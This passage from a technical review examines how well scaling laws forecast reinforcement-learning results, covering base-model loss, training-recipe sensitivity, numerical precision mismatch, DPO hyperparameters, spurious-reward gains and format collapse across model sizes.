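Only the last of these extends the law to a larger model, one 3.4 times the size of the next largest. Its error is about three times as large as the other errors, and Shen and colleagues treat it as their best estimate of the error for extrapolating to larger models. They also ran RL on two checkpoints at each of two new sizes, 32 and 410 million parameters. The reference score was higher than the law predicted in all four cases, by up to 0.5 points at the smaller size and by 1.9 and 3.2 points at the larger. Four runs are too few to establish a bias, but they suggest that the law may predict scores that are too low for larger models.

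The slope formula fails on easy tests. On the easiest puzzles the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon approached their best possible scores, so their measured slopes were small even though they were the strongest models. The sigmoid explains why. Its slope for a tenfold increase in compute is

B · ln(10) · s(1 − s) · (A − R₀)

where s is the share of the total gain already made. With B = 1 and a total gain of 40 points, the slope is 23 points when s is 0.5 and 8 points when s is 0.9. A developer who compares base models on a test that the best ones have nearly mastered would wrongly conclude that they benefit least from RL.

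To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems, and tested the resulting models on 500 held-out problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose roughly in line with log T. Loss fell as tokens accumulated in the single pretraining run, so the replication can't separate the effects of loss and tokens. It also used only one model size, so it doesn't test a forecast for a larger model.

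The law can also help divide a total compute budget between pretraining and RL. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was best. Many other splits did almost as well. These results are for pass@1; for pass@16, adding compute to pretraining often helped more than adding it to RL.

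### Longer forecasts in games

RL scaling laws predate their use in language models. Zheng and colleagues recount that Jones (2021) and Neumann and Gros (2023) found predictable growth in the Elo ratings of agents based on AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Jones also found that the law changed in a regular way with the size of the game. For single-player games, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured an agent's performance as the least compute needed to match it. This measure gave regular curves and helped in choosing a model size, but it could not forecast how well an agent would perform because it expressed performance as compute.

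Zheng and colleagues tested their forecasts over a much wider range than the language-model studies did. They trained convolutional networks to play Starpilot, a space shooter, and recurrent networks to play Craftax, a survival game. All the agents learned from scratch with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The researchers fitted scaling laws to budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations and tested them at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. The best model size grew with compute, so the agents at 10¹⁹ operations were over seven times larger than the best ones at 10¹⁷.

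| Game | Compute | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 |

An error of 11 points means an agent as strong as forecast would beat the actual agent in about 61% of comparisons instead of 50%. This is respectable for an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude, and much better than assuming no further progress.

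In Craftax, however, the law predicted a gain of 224 Elo points from the last tenfold increase in compute, while agents of the recommended size gained 123. The law slightly underestimated performance at 10¹⁸ but overestimated it at 10¹⁹, which could mean that progress was starting to level off.

Choosing a good configuration was easier than predicting its performance. At 10¹⁸ operations, the scaling law overestimated the best model size by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax, but using the predicted sizes lowered performance by only 8 and 25 Elo points, respectively.

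The ranking of model sizes also reversed in Craftax, where a larger model was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from the additional experience it could gather with the same compute. For this reason, they left the 10¹⁴ results out of the hyperparameter fits, and they doubt that a single law holds for every environment.

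These agents had no pretraining, so the forecasts did not have to account for differences between base models. The forecasts are evidence that long forecasts are possible even though RL generates its own training data.

### When more pretraining stops helping

Under the joint law, more pretraining always raises the score after RL, but *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains can stop. The study trained more than 100 models from scratch, mainly with 1 and 4 billion parameters. For the results below, the models went through pretraining on general web text, further pretraining on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematics, and then supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems.

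After fine-tuning alone, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics by majority vote over 16 answers was 8% with 20 billion tokens of general pretraining, 15% with 80 billion and 17% with 320 billion. RL added a fairly steady amount on top. The results after RL were:

| Parameters | General tokens | Mathematics, single answer | Other tasks, majority of 16 | Other tasks, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
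| 1 billion | 80 billion | 18.0% | 31.0% | 65.3% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 17.5% | 31.6% | 64.9% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 20.1% | 29.9% | 62.6% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 15.7% | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 27.8% | 33.2% | 66.2% |

Qi and colleagues put saturation at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. They report that scores on tasks outside mathematics, including code and logic, fall by about two points between 160 and 320 billion tokens.

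Springer and colleagues (2025) had already reported that overtrained models, those trained on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, can be harder to fine-tune. Qi and colleagues summarize that work as showing that more pretraining doesn't always improve a model's performance after supervised fine-tuning and can reduce it. They also class it with studies of intermediate checkpoints, which they warn may understate performance because the learning rate has not finished decaying. Qi and colleagues trained all their own models through the full schedule, so that problem can't explain the plateau in *EvoLM*.

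Shen and colleagues argue that diminishing returns are compatible with their law because pretraining loss falls more and more slowly, so a score that depends on it must also rise more slowly. This explains only part of the plateau. Under the 2022 pretraining law with corrected constants, each time the number of tokens quadruples, the loss falls 60% as much as it did the time before. The gains after fine-tuning shrank faster than that, from seven points to two. A decline in the score is even harder to reconcile with their law, because f can only rise as the loss falls.

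Different amounts of overtraining don't explain the disagreement. One of the extra chess models had 32 million parameters and was trained on 13.7 billion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 320 for the most heavily trained 1-billion-parameter model in the table. Yet the law's error for that chess model was about half a point.

The match between pretraining data and test is a better explanation. The chess models were trained on chess throughout and tested on chess, and the 1-billion-parameter replication used mostly mathematical text and a mathematics test. In *EvoLM*, the extra tokens were general web text, and performance declined most clearly on tasks that the RL stage did not train. The mathematics score after RL was highest at 320 billion tokens.

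One result in the table conflicts with the joint law. With 80 billion tokens each, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after RL than the 1-billion one, although the corrected pretraining constants would give it a clearly lower loss (2.25 against 2.39). With 160 billion tokens, it was ten points ahead on mathematics. A developer comparing the two only at 80 billion tokens would have concluded that size didn't matter. The larger model's weak result there could be due to poorly chosen hyperparameters or a real threshold in pretraining. Repeating the comparison with separate tuning at each size would help distinguish these explanations.

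*EvoLM* also shows that the choice of loss matters. Qi and colleagues pretrained a model on 160 billion general tokens, then continued pretraining on up to 50 billion more, mostly mathematics. Accuracy on general language tasks gradually fell as they added more of these tokens, but the best mixture raised the fine-tuned model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 6% to 21%, and RL gains grew with the amount of mathematical text. A forecast based on general language ability would have wrongly predicted a decline, so the developer of the mathematics tutor should measure the base model's loss on mathematical text.

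## How much results depend on the training recipe

After choosing a base model, a developer still has to choose a training recipe, and a scaling law fitted to one recipe holds every choice in it fixed. If small changes to the recipe shift the curve a lot, the developer can trust the law's forecasts only for that exact recipe.

### Large effects that shrink in a better recipe

Before settling on ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues separately tested changes to a recipe close to GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy. The runs took about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or longer if a change proved stable. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling by a wide margin. The first replaced the loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with either of two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO. The second used 32-bit precision in the output layer, which scores each possible next token. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. For comparison,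 moving ScaleRL from the 8-billion-parameter model to the much larger Llama-4 Scout raised its ceiling from 0.61 to 0.71.

The DAPO loss limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, and changing this limit alone also moved the ceiling. As Khatri and colleagues loosened it, the ceiling rose, peaked over a range of values and then fell. CISPO has a similar limit, but setting it to 4, 5 or 8 made no significant difference.

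They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all agreed to within the margin of 0.02. Going back to the DAPO loss or the less precise output layer, which had lowered the ceiling so much in the starting recipe, now hardly affected it. The main differences were in efficiency. When the researchers refitted the curves with a common ceiling, the exponent B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO loss. If both curves had the same midpoint, the DAPO version would need 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain.

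Sceptics can point out that one choice shifted a ceiling by 0.09 and that its effect depended on the rest of the recipe, so a developer can't measure the effect of each choice separately and add them up. Defenders can answer that the ceiling barely moved once the recipe was good. But the model and the problems don't set a single limit for all good recipes, because larger batches and longer responses each raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645.

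The first set of ceilings is also less certain than the second. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 4,000-hour run provides only 2,500 hours of data. The starting recipe also became unstable at about 3,500 hours, whereas the margin of 0.02 comes from repeats of a stable recipe in much longer runs. If instability was already slowing the less precise run, its fitted ceiling of 0.52 partly reflects that instability rather than the level a stable run would reach.

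### How rounding distorts the update

Rounding in one layer can matter so much because the generator and the trainer usually run the policy in different programs. The generator uses an inference engine built for speed, while the trainer uses an engine that recomputes the probability of every token before it updates the weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two on identical Qwen3-8B weights and finds different probabilities for the same tokens. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces such differences to numerical precision, the points at which each program rounds, the low-level routines, and the order in which they add numbers. The order matters because a computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

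RL algorithms estimate how to change a policy from responses that this policy wrote. If a slightly different policy wrote them, the estimate is biased, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by

ρ = π_train / π_gen

where π_train is the probability that the training engine gives the token and π_gen is the probability under which the inference engine sampled it.

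Suppose the output layer uses bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two engines compute almost the same score in this range for a token, but the values fall on either side of a rounding boundary, the rounded scores differ by 0.125. This changes the probability of a rare token by about 13%, because e^0.125 ≈ 1.13, but changes a probability of 99% by only about 0.1%. The relative error is therefore largest for unlikely tokens, which a policy must sample to try something new. In 32-bit precision, neighbouring numbers in the same range are about 0.000002 apart.

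The GRPO and DAPO losses also use ρ to limit the size of an update. If a token belongs to a correct response and ρ is above a limit such as 1.2, the loss stops raising the token's probability. If learning has raised the probability by 10% since the engine generated the response, and rounding adds another 13%, ρ is about 1.24 and the token drops out of the update, although learning alone produced only half the increase that the limit allows. CISPO caps the weight of such a token but keeps it in the update. This may be why the precision fix mattered less once ScaleRL had adopted CISPO.

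Correcting each token still leaves part of the error. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the per-token ratio corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not the chance of having reached that text. Errors in the token probabilities multiply along a response. With independent errors of 1% on each of 10,000 tokens, the probability of the whole response is typically off by a factor of about e^(0.01 × √10,000), or 2.7.

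Whether the mismatch stays constant during training matters for forecasting. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly constant, from the lag between the two engines' weights, which grows with the size of the updates. A constant discrepancy is compatible with a scaling law because it would help determine the curve's constants. But its effects can be less regular. In the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), correcting with ρ sometimes only postponed a collapse, and the paper proposes changing the learning-rate schedule instead. A curve fitted to the stable period would not predict such a collapse.

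How much precision matters can also depend on the model. Within ScaleRL, the 32-bit output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but improved results on the larger Scout. This supports the sceptic's case better than the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 does, because a developer who tested the layer only on the smaller model might have dropped it as unnecessary. The evidence is thin, though, since Khatri and colleagues compared one Scout run with the 32-bit layer and one without, and Scout differs from the smaller model in architecture as well as size.

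### Rankings that change with model size

Li tested whether the best algorithm at one model size is also the best at another. The study, published in March 2026, covers eight algorithms in about 240 runs, using instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the algorithms used the same code, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The models were trained on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection and tested on 1,319 others.

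Besides supervised fine-tuning, DPO and IPO, the comparison included KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO, which drops the frozen starting policy from the DPO loss and averages log probabilities over the length of each response. SGRPO is a version of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Algorithm | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
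|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning was 15.7 points ahead of SimPO, but at 7 billion it was 9.4 points behind. DPO went from 5.3 points behind supervised fine-tuning to 7.4 points ahead. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking. It was nearly complete, but IPO stayed ahead of KTO.

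Part of the change comes from formatting, because the scores above count a correct answer only if it is in the expected format. When the scorer accepts the right number in any format, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, and SimPO falls to fourth of five with 81.0%. Supervised fine-tuning still leads at 1.5 billion under this scoring and is last at 7 billion with 80.3%. SimPO's first place therefore depends on formatting, but supervised fine-tuning and DPO switch order between the two sizes under either scoring method. The 3-billion scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability, because the untrained model at that size got 62.9% right in any format and only 10.7% in the expected one.

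Li ranks the design decisions by how many percentage points each can change:

- about 50 for model size
- about 10 for the training paradigm
- about 9 for RL on the policy's own responses instead of training on a fixed dataset
- about 1 for the choice of loss function

The first estimate reflects differences between the models more than the effects of post-training, because accuracy already rises by 56 points from the smallest model to the largest before post-training. The third estimate relies on comparing SGRPO with DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and SGRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by only 3.6 points.

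The estimate for the loss function comes from a separate experiment that compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each method. After a correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with five seeds, two methods that vary that much must differ by about six points to pass the corrected threshold. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, and that lead could be real, so the data don't support an estimate as low as one point.

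These differences are also specific to one task. The gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems, and on general reasoning tests. The MATH gap is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, so the methods' ranking there is meaningless.

The study also covers only one model family, and its preference pairs came from the models' own answers, not from people. It has no RL runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether SGRPO would have kept its lead at those sizes. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every parameter.

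Recipes that use the same named algorithm can differ greatly, and CISPO is an example. Khatri and colleagues chose the CISPO loss for ScaleRL, but Li's CISPO runs scored 0.2% and 5.2%, far below the untrained models. Li kept the ratio ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, and these limits affected 73 to 85% of the ratios. Khatri and colleagues used upper limits between 4 and 8, which worked. The two versions may differ in other ways too.

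### Equal DPO losses, different policies

A fair comparison across sizes requires keeping the recipe the same at each size, and it isn't obvious what that means. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout and set β to 0.1 for all the preference methods in the main comparison. Papers on DPO usually write β for the constant τ in the loss, which is unrelated to the β in the overoptimization laws.

In August 2026, Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that β does two jobs. Write Δ for the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βΔ). β determines how large the margin must be before the loss flattens, but it also multiplies the gradient. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate η, one step raises the margin by roughly

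ηβ · g² · σ(−βΔ)

where g measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the model's parameters. Training stalls when this increase is too small to stand out from the random variation between steps. Two runs with the same ηβ and the same g stall at the same value of βΔ, and therefore at the same loss. If one has half the β of the other, its margin is twice as large.

For example, a loss of 0.52 corresponds to βΔ = 0.38 if every pair has the same margin. The margin is then 38 nats with β = 0.01 and 19 nats with β = 0.02. The loss is the same, but the first policy has moved much further from its starting point. Kruzhilov's runs show the effect after six passes through the data:

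| Preference data and model | β | Validation loss | KL divergence per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.814 and 0.278 | 2.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 | 10.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.721 and 0.116 | 6.2 |

In each row, the run with the smaller β had a proportionally higher learning rate. The first row averages four seeds, and the others use one each. The two policies in the first row also differed by about 14 points in their win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses. The validation losses don't always match. On a third dataset, HH-RLHF, they differed by up to 0.03 early in training.

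When β is very small, the updates are so weak that the policy hardly leaves its starting point, which contradicts the usual advice that a smaller β lets the policy move further. With the learning rate fixed on HelpSteer3, KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 1.00 at β = 0.0025 and 0.02 at β = 0.2.

This matters for comparisons across sizes because g depends on the model. In Kruzhilov's approximation, the margin at which training stalls is

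Δ = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1)

where the threshold t is inversely proportional to ηg². Take β = 0.01 and an invented threshold of 0.002 for a small model, which gives a margin of 139 nats. If g² is four times as large in a bigger model, the threshold falls to 0.0005 and the margin rises to 294. The researcher has changed neither β nor the learning rate, yet the larger model moves about twice as far. A difference in scores between the two sizes could then come from the extra movement.

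Kruzhilov used LoRA to train models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and did not compare sizes within one model family. The results in the table also used plain gradient descent, whereas Li and most developers use AdamW. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels the effect of β on update size at ordinary values of β. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain Li's reversal. But the DPO loss still depends only on βΔ under AdamW, so researchers also have to measure KL divergence to know whether two model sizes received equivalent training.

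The same β also has different effects in different methods. DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the tokens of a response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average. For a 100-token response, β = 0.1 gives each token a hundredth of the weight in SimPO that it has in DPO. At that setting, SimPO's loss hardly flattens as the margin between the two responses grows, so training keeps widening it. This could be one reason for SimPO's poor results in the smaller models, and a different β might have avoided the problem.

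### Telling a reversal from tuning and noise

A reversal in the ranking of methods is genuine if each method uses its best settings at each size and the gaps between methods are larger than the variation between repeated runs. Li's data rule out some of the other explanations for a reversal.

Seed noise can't explain the gap at 1.5 billion parameters, where three repeats of each method had standard deviations of at most 1.8 points. The noise at 7 billion is unknown because a software bug gave every repeat the same order of data, which made the repeats identical and their reported spread of zero meaningless. Li fixed the bug and repeated runs at the two middle sizes, but not at 7 billion. At 3 billion, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Noise of that size could easily reorder DPO, IPO and KTO at 7 billion, where they are within four points of each other,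 but it is unlikely to produce a 25-point swing between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning.

LoRA is also an unlikely cause. At 3 billion parameters, Li trained three of the methods with and without LoRA, and no score changed by more than 1.6 points. However, there is no 7-billion-parameter run without LoRA, so it can't be ruled out.

The study can't rule out unequal tuning as the explanation, because it used one learning rate for every method and size. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), shows how much tuning can matter. It varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The Mistral-based model did best at β = 0.01, where its win rate rose from 7.6% to 16.3%. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02, with 10.5%. At 0.01, the best setting for the Mistral-based model, Tulu 2 scored 7.9%, which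 was worse than its 8.5% before DPO. Tuning β alone also reversed an earlier finding that ORPO beat DPO.

The missing experiment would take little compute. A DPO run at 7 billion parameters took Li about six GPU-hours, so trying five learning rates with three values of β would take about 90. If supervised fine-tuning still fell from first to last after such a search, the reversal would be much harder to dispute.

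The batch-size results of Khatri and colleagues are a more convincing reversal, though the ranking changed with compute rather than model size. Smaller batches led early in training and fell behind later, much like the invented recipes whose exact curves crossed. The fitted ceilings were 0.605 and 0.610 for the two smaller batch sizes and 0.645 for the largest. The largest batch size's lead exceeds the 0.02 margin, so seed noise is an unlikely cause.

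### When the appeal to good recipes becomes circular

A defender of scaling laws can reply that only stable, well-tuned recipes should follow them. Khatri and colleagues limit their claim to "stable, scalable recipes". This restriction is reasonable in itself, since pretraining laws also come from carefully tuned runs, and a hyperparameter search by Lourie and colleagues showed that poor tuning can hide a scaling law.

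The claim that stable recipes follow scaling laws becomes circular when researchers call a recipe stable because it followed its predicted curve. Any run that departs from its forecast then counts as unstable, so no result could count against the law. To avoid this, researchers need to measure stability before the forecast period and without reference to the forecast.

One possible warning sign of failure is the share of responses cut off by the length limit, with 10% as the threshold. But Khatri and colleagues identified that threshold from the same experiments it explains, and it may depend on the setting. They give it only for the standard batch size, and suggest that larger batches tolerate truncation better because more complete responses remain. The share of truncated responses also may not predict every failure. Several GSPO runs diverged midway, and the researchers looked for a bug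 but found none.

Khatri and colleagues chose ScaleRL's components partly because they were stable and had high fitted ceilings, so the accuracy of its forecasts doesn't show how well a developer could forecast an arbitrary recipe. Versions of ScaleRL with one choice reversed also followed their fitted curves, as did a recipe from another company, MiniMax. The result therefore depends less on one hand-picked recipe, although MiniMax's recipe shares CISPO and a 32-bit output layer with ScaleRL.

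A fair test would set the criterion for stability in advance and apply it to every run at the end of the fitting period. Researchers would then report how many of the runs that passed, including any that later collapsed, matched their forecasts. They would also have to repeat the test on larger models, because stability can change with the model. GSPO runs that diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model recovered when restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but on Scout the instability returned after repeated restarts. A developer who has shown that a recipe is stable in small runs must therefore still predict whether it will be stable in the large one, and a curve fitted to pass rates can't predict that.

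## How much results depend on the base model and the data mixture

Base models with the same number of parameters can respond very differently to the same training. A developer who experiments on one family of models and then trains another needs to know which properties besides parameter count affect the results, and how to measure them before RL begins.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark started at 49.4% and rose under all of them:

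| Reward | Responses that earn a 1 | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

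Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they gave Qwen2.5-Math almost three quarters of the gain it got from correct answers. They did little for other model families. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama 3 models generally got no better, or got worse, with random rewards or incorrect labels. Size also mattered within Qwen2.5-Math, where the 7-billion-parameter model improved within 50 steps of training on random rewards and the 1.5-billion-parameter model began to improve only after 100.

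Shao and colleagues link part of the gain to a behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, about 90% of answers contained code.

The increased use of code can't explain all of the 21.4-point gain from the random reward. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points to the score, and raising it to 100% would have added 11.5. Answers of at least one type must therefore also have become more accurate, or easier to score.

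A random reward should raise and lower each response's probability equally often, so it is also unclear how it can favour any habit. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08 because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Tokens that are already likely therefore have more room to rise, which could strengthen the model's existing habits.

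### Learning, recall or format

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

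Random rewards produced smaller gains on tests that the model had memorized less. Given the same portion of each problem, Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none from AIME 2025. The random reward added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of every model in the study, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one of the test's 30 questions. But AIME is also harder than MATH-500, so gains would have been somewhat smaller there even without a difference in memorization. On AIME 2024, the random reward produced two thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers, only slightly less than the proportion on MATH-500.

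Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it can't have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence about competition problems, because a habit such as writing code might help with those but not with long calculations.

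The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, lowers the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent gain only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

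Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both the memory explanation and the one based on GRPO's limit. They derive a bound on the bias that the limit introduces and conclude that the bias is too small to provide a learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts the earlier finding that the effect is confined to Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that RL switches a model from reasoning to recall, which would explain why a model that had memorized the answers didn't give them before training. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) notes that the studies used different prompts, limits and models, and treats the question as open.

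Even with the dispute unsettled, developers have reason to be cautious about forecasts. A Qwen model's MATH-500 scores may rise quickly as it recovers existing ability and more slowly as it learns from correct answers, so a curve fitted to the first 50 steps would capture mostly the recovery. Developers can check for this inexpensively by running a control with random rewards and by testing on a benchmark newer than the base model. The same caution applies to comparisons between training methods. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that need few or no correct labels, and both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the other models tested.

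### Reasoning habits before RL

The experiments with random rewards suggest that existing habits influence what RL achieves, but they don't isolate the habits as the cause. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) isolates their effect by changing the habits and repeating the training. It compares Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

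Before RL, Qwen showed four habits more often than Llama: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked examples of these habits and then repeated the RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone did not explain the improvement.

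Priming (this brief fine-tuning before RL) therefore removed the difference on this task, although the Qwen model in the comparison had not been primed. Priming improved Qwen too.

The examples were Countdown puzzles, so they could have taught Llama something specific to the game. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues used another Qwen model to rewrite mathematical web pages as questions with worked reasoning. They made one set that contained the habits and a control set that had few of them, each with 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. Llama again caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after the control. A Qwen model wrote both sets, so exposure to Qwen's style can't explain the difference.

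This supports the sceptic's premise that parameter count leaves out something important, and shows that a developer can measure it before RL by counting habits in a sample of responses. Such a count is easier to compare between companies than pretraining loss, which predicted results well among the chess models. But no formula yet predicts results from the count, and the useful habits probably differ by task. Model size is a poor substitute for the count. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the habits overall than the 3-billion-parameter model, but it still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

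### Different sizes, different formats

Gandhi's two models came from companies that trained them on different, largely undisclosed data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data combined mathematical text with collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

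- TinyGSM, with 12.3 million solutions in simple Python code
- OpenMathInstruct1, with 1.8 million solutions in a different style of code
- OpenMathInstruct2, with 14 million solutions in ordinary language

They then trained the models with RL on grade-school word problems. Before RL, each model answered in a mixture of formats. During RL, it soon settled on one format and almost stopped using the others. For the 150-million-parameter model, this happened within the first pass through the problems, when pass@1 rose the most.

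After identical pretraining, the smaller model settled on TinyGSM code and the larger one on ordinary language. This is the most direct evidence that scale and data interact. If the developer of the mathematics tutor had run a trial with the small model, they would have expected explanations in Python, but the full-size model would have produced them in words.

Suppose that RL only moves probability between two formats, code and words, and that the accuracy of each stays fixed during training. The model will eventually settle on the more accurate format, however small its lead. If both accuracies rise smoothly with model size, but accuracy in words rises faster, the preferred format will switch abruptly from code to words at the size where the two curves cross. A developer could predict that size by measuring both accuracies in several small models.

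The 1-billion model's results don't fit this simple account. Ordinary language became its dominant format during RL, despite starting as the rarest format and being less accurate than TinyGSM code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in words, which would mean that accuracy in words improved faster during RL than accuracy in code. Measuring the model before RL would not have revealed this.

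A change in the pretraining data had a similarly abrupt effect. Two 150-million-parameter models were pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. Both began RL with a similar mixture of formats. The first wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but RL shifted it towards the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. RL shifted the second towards the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and it ended with lower accuracy than the first, after a decline late in training. A smooth formula fitted to the amount of each dataset would probably not have predicted this switch.

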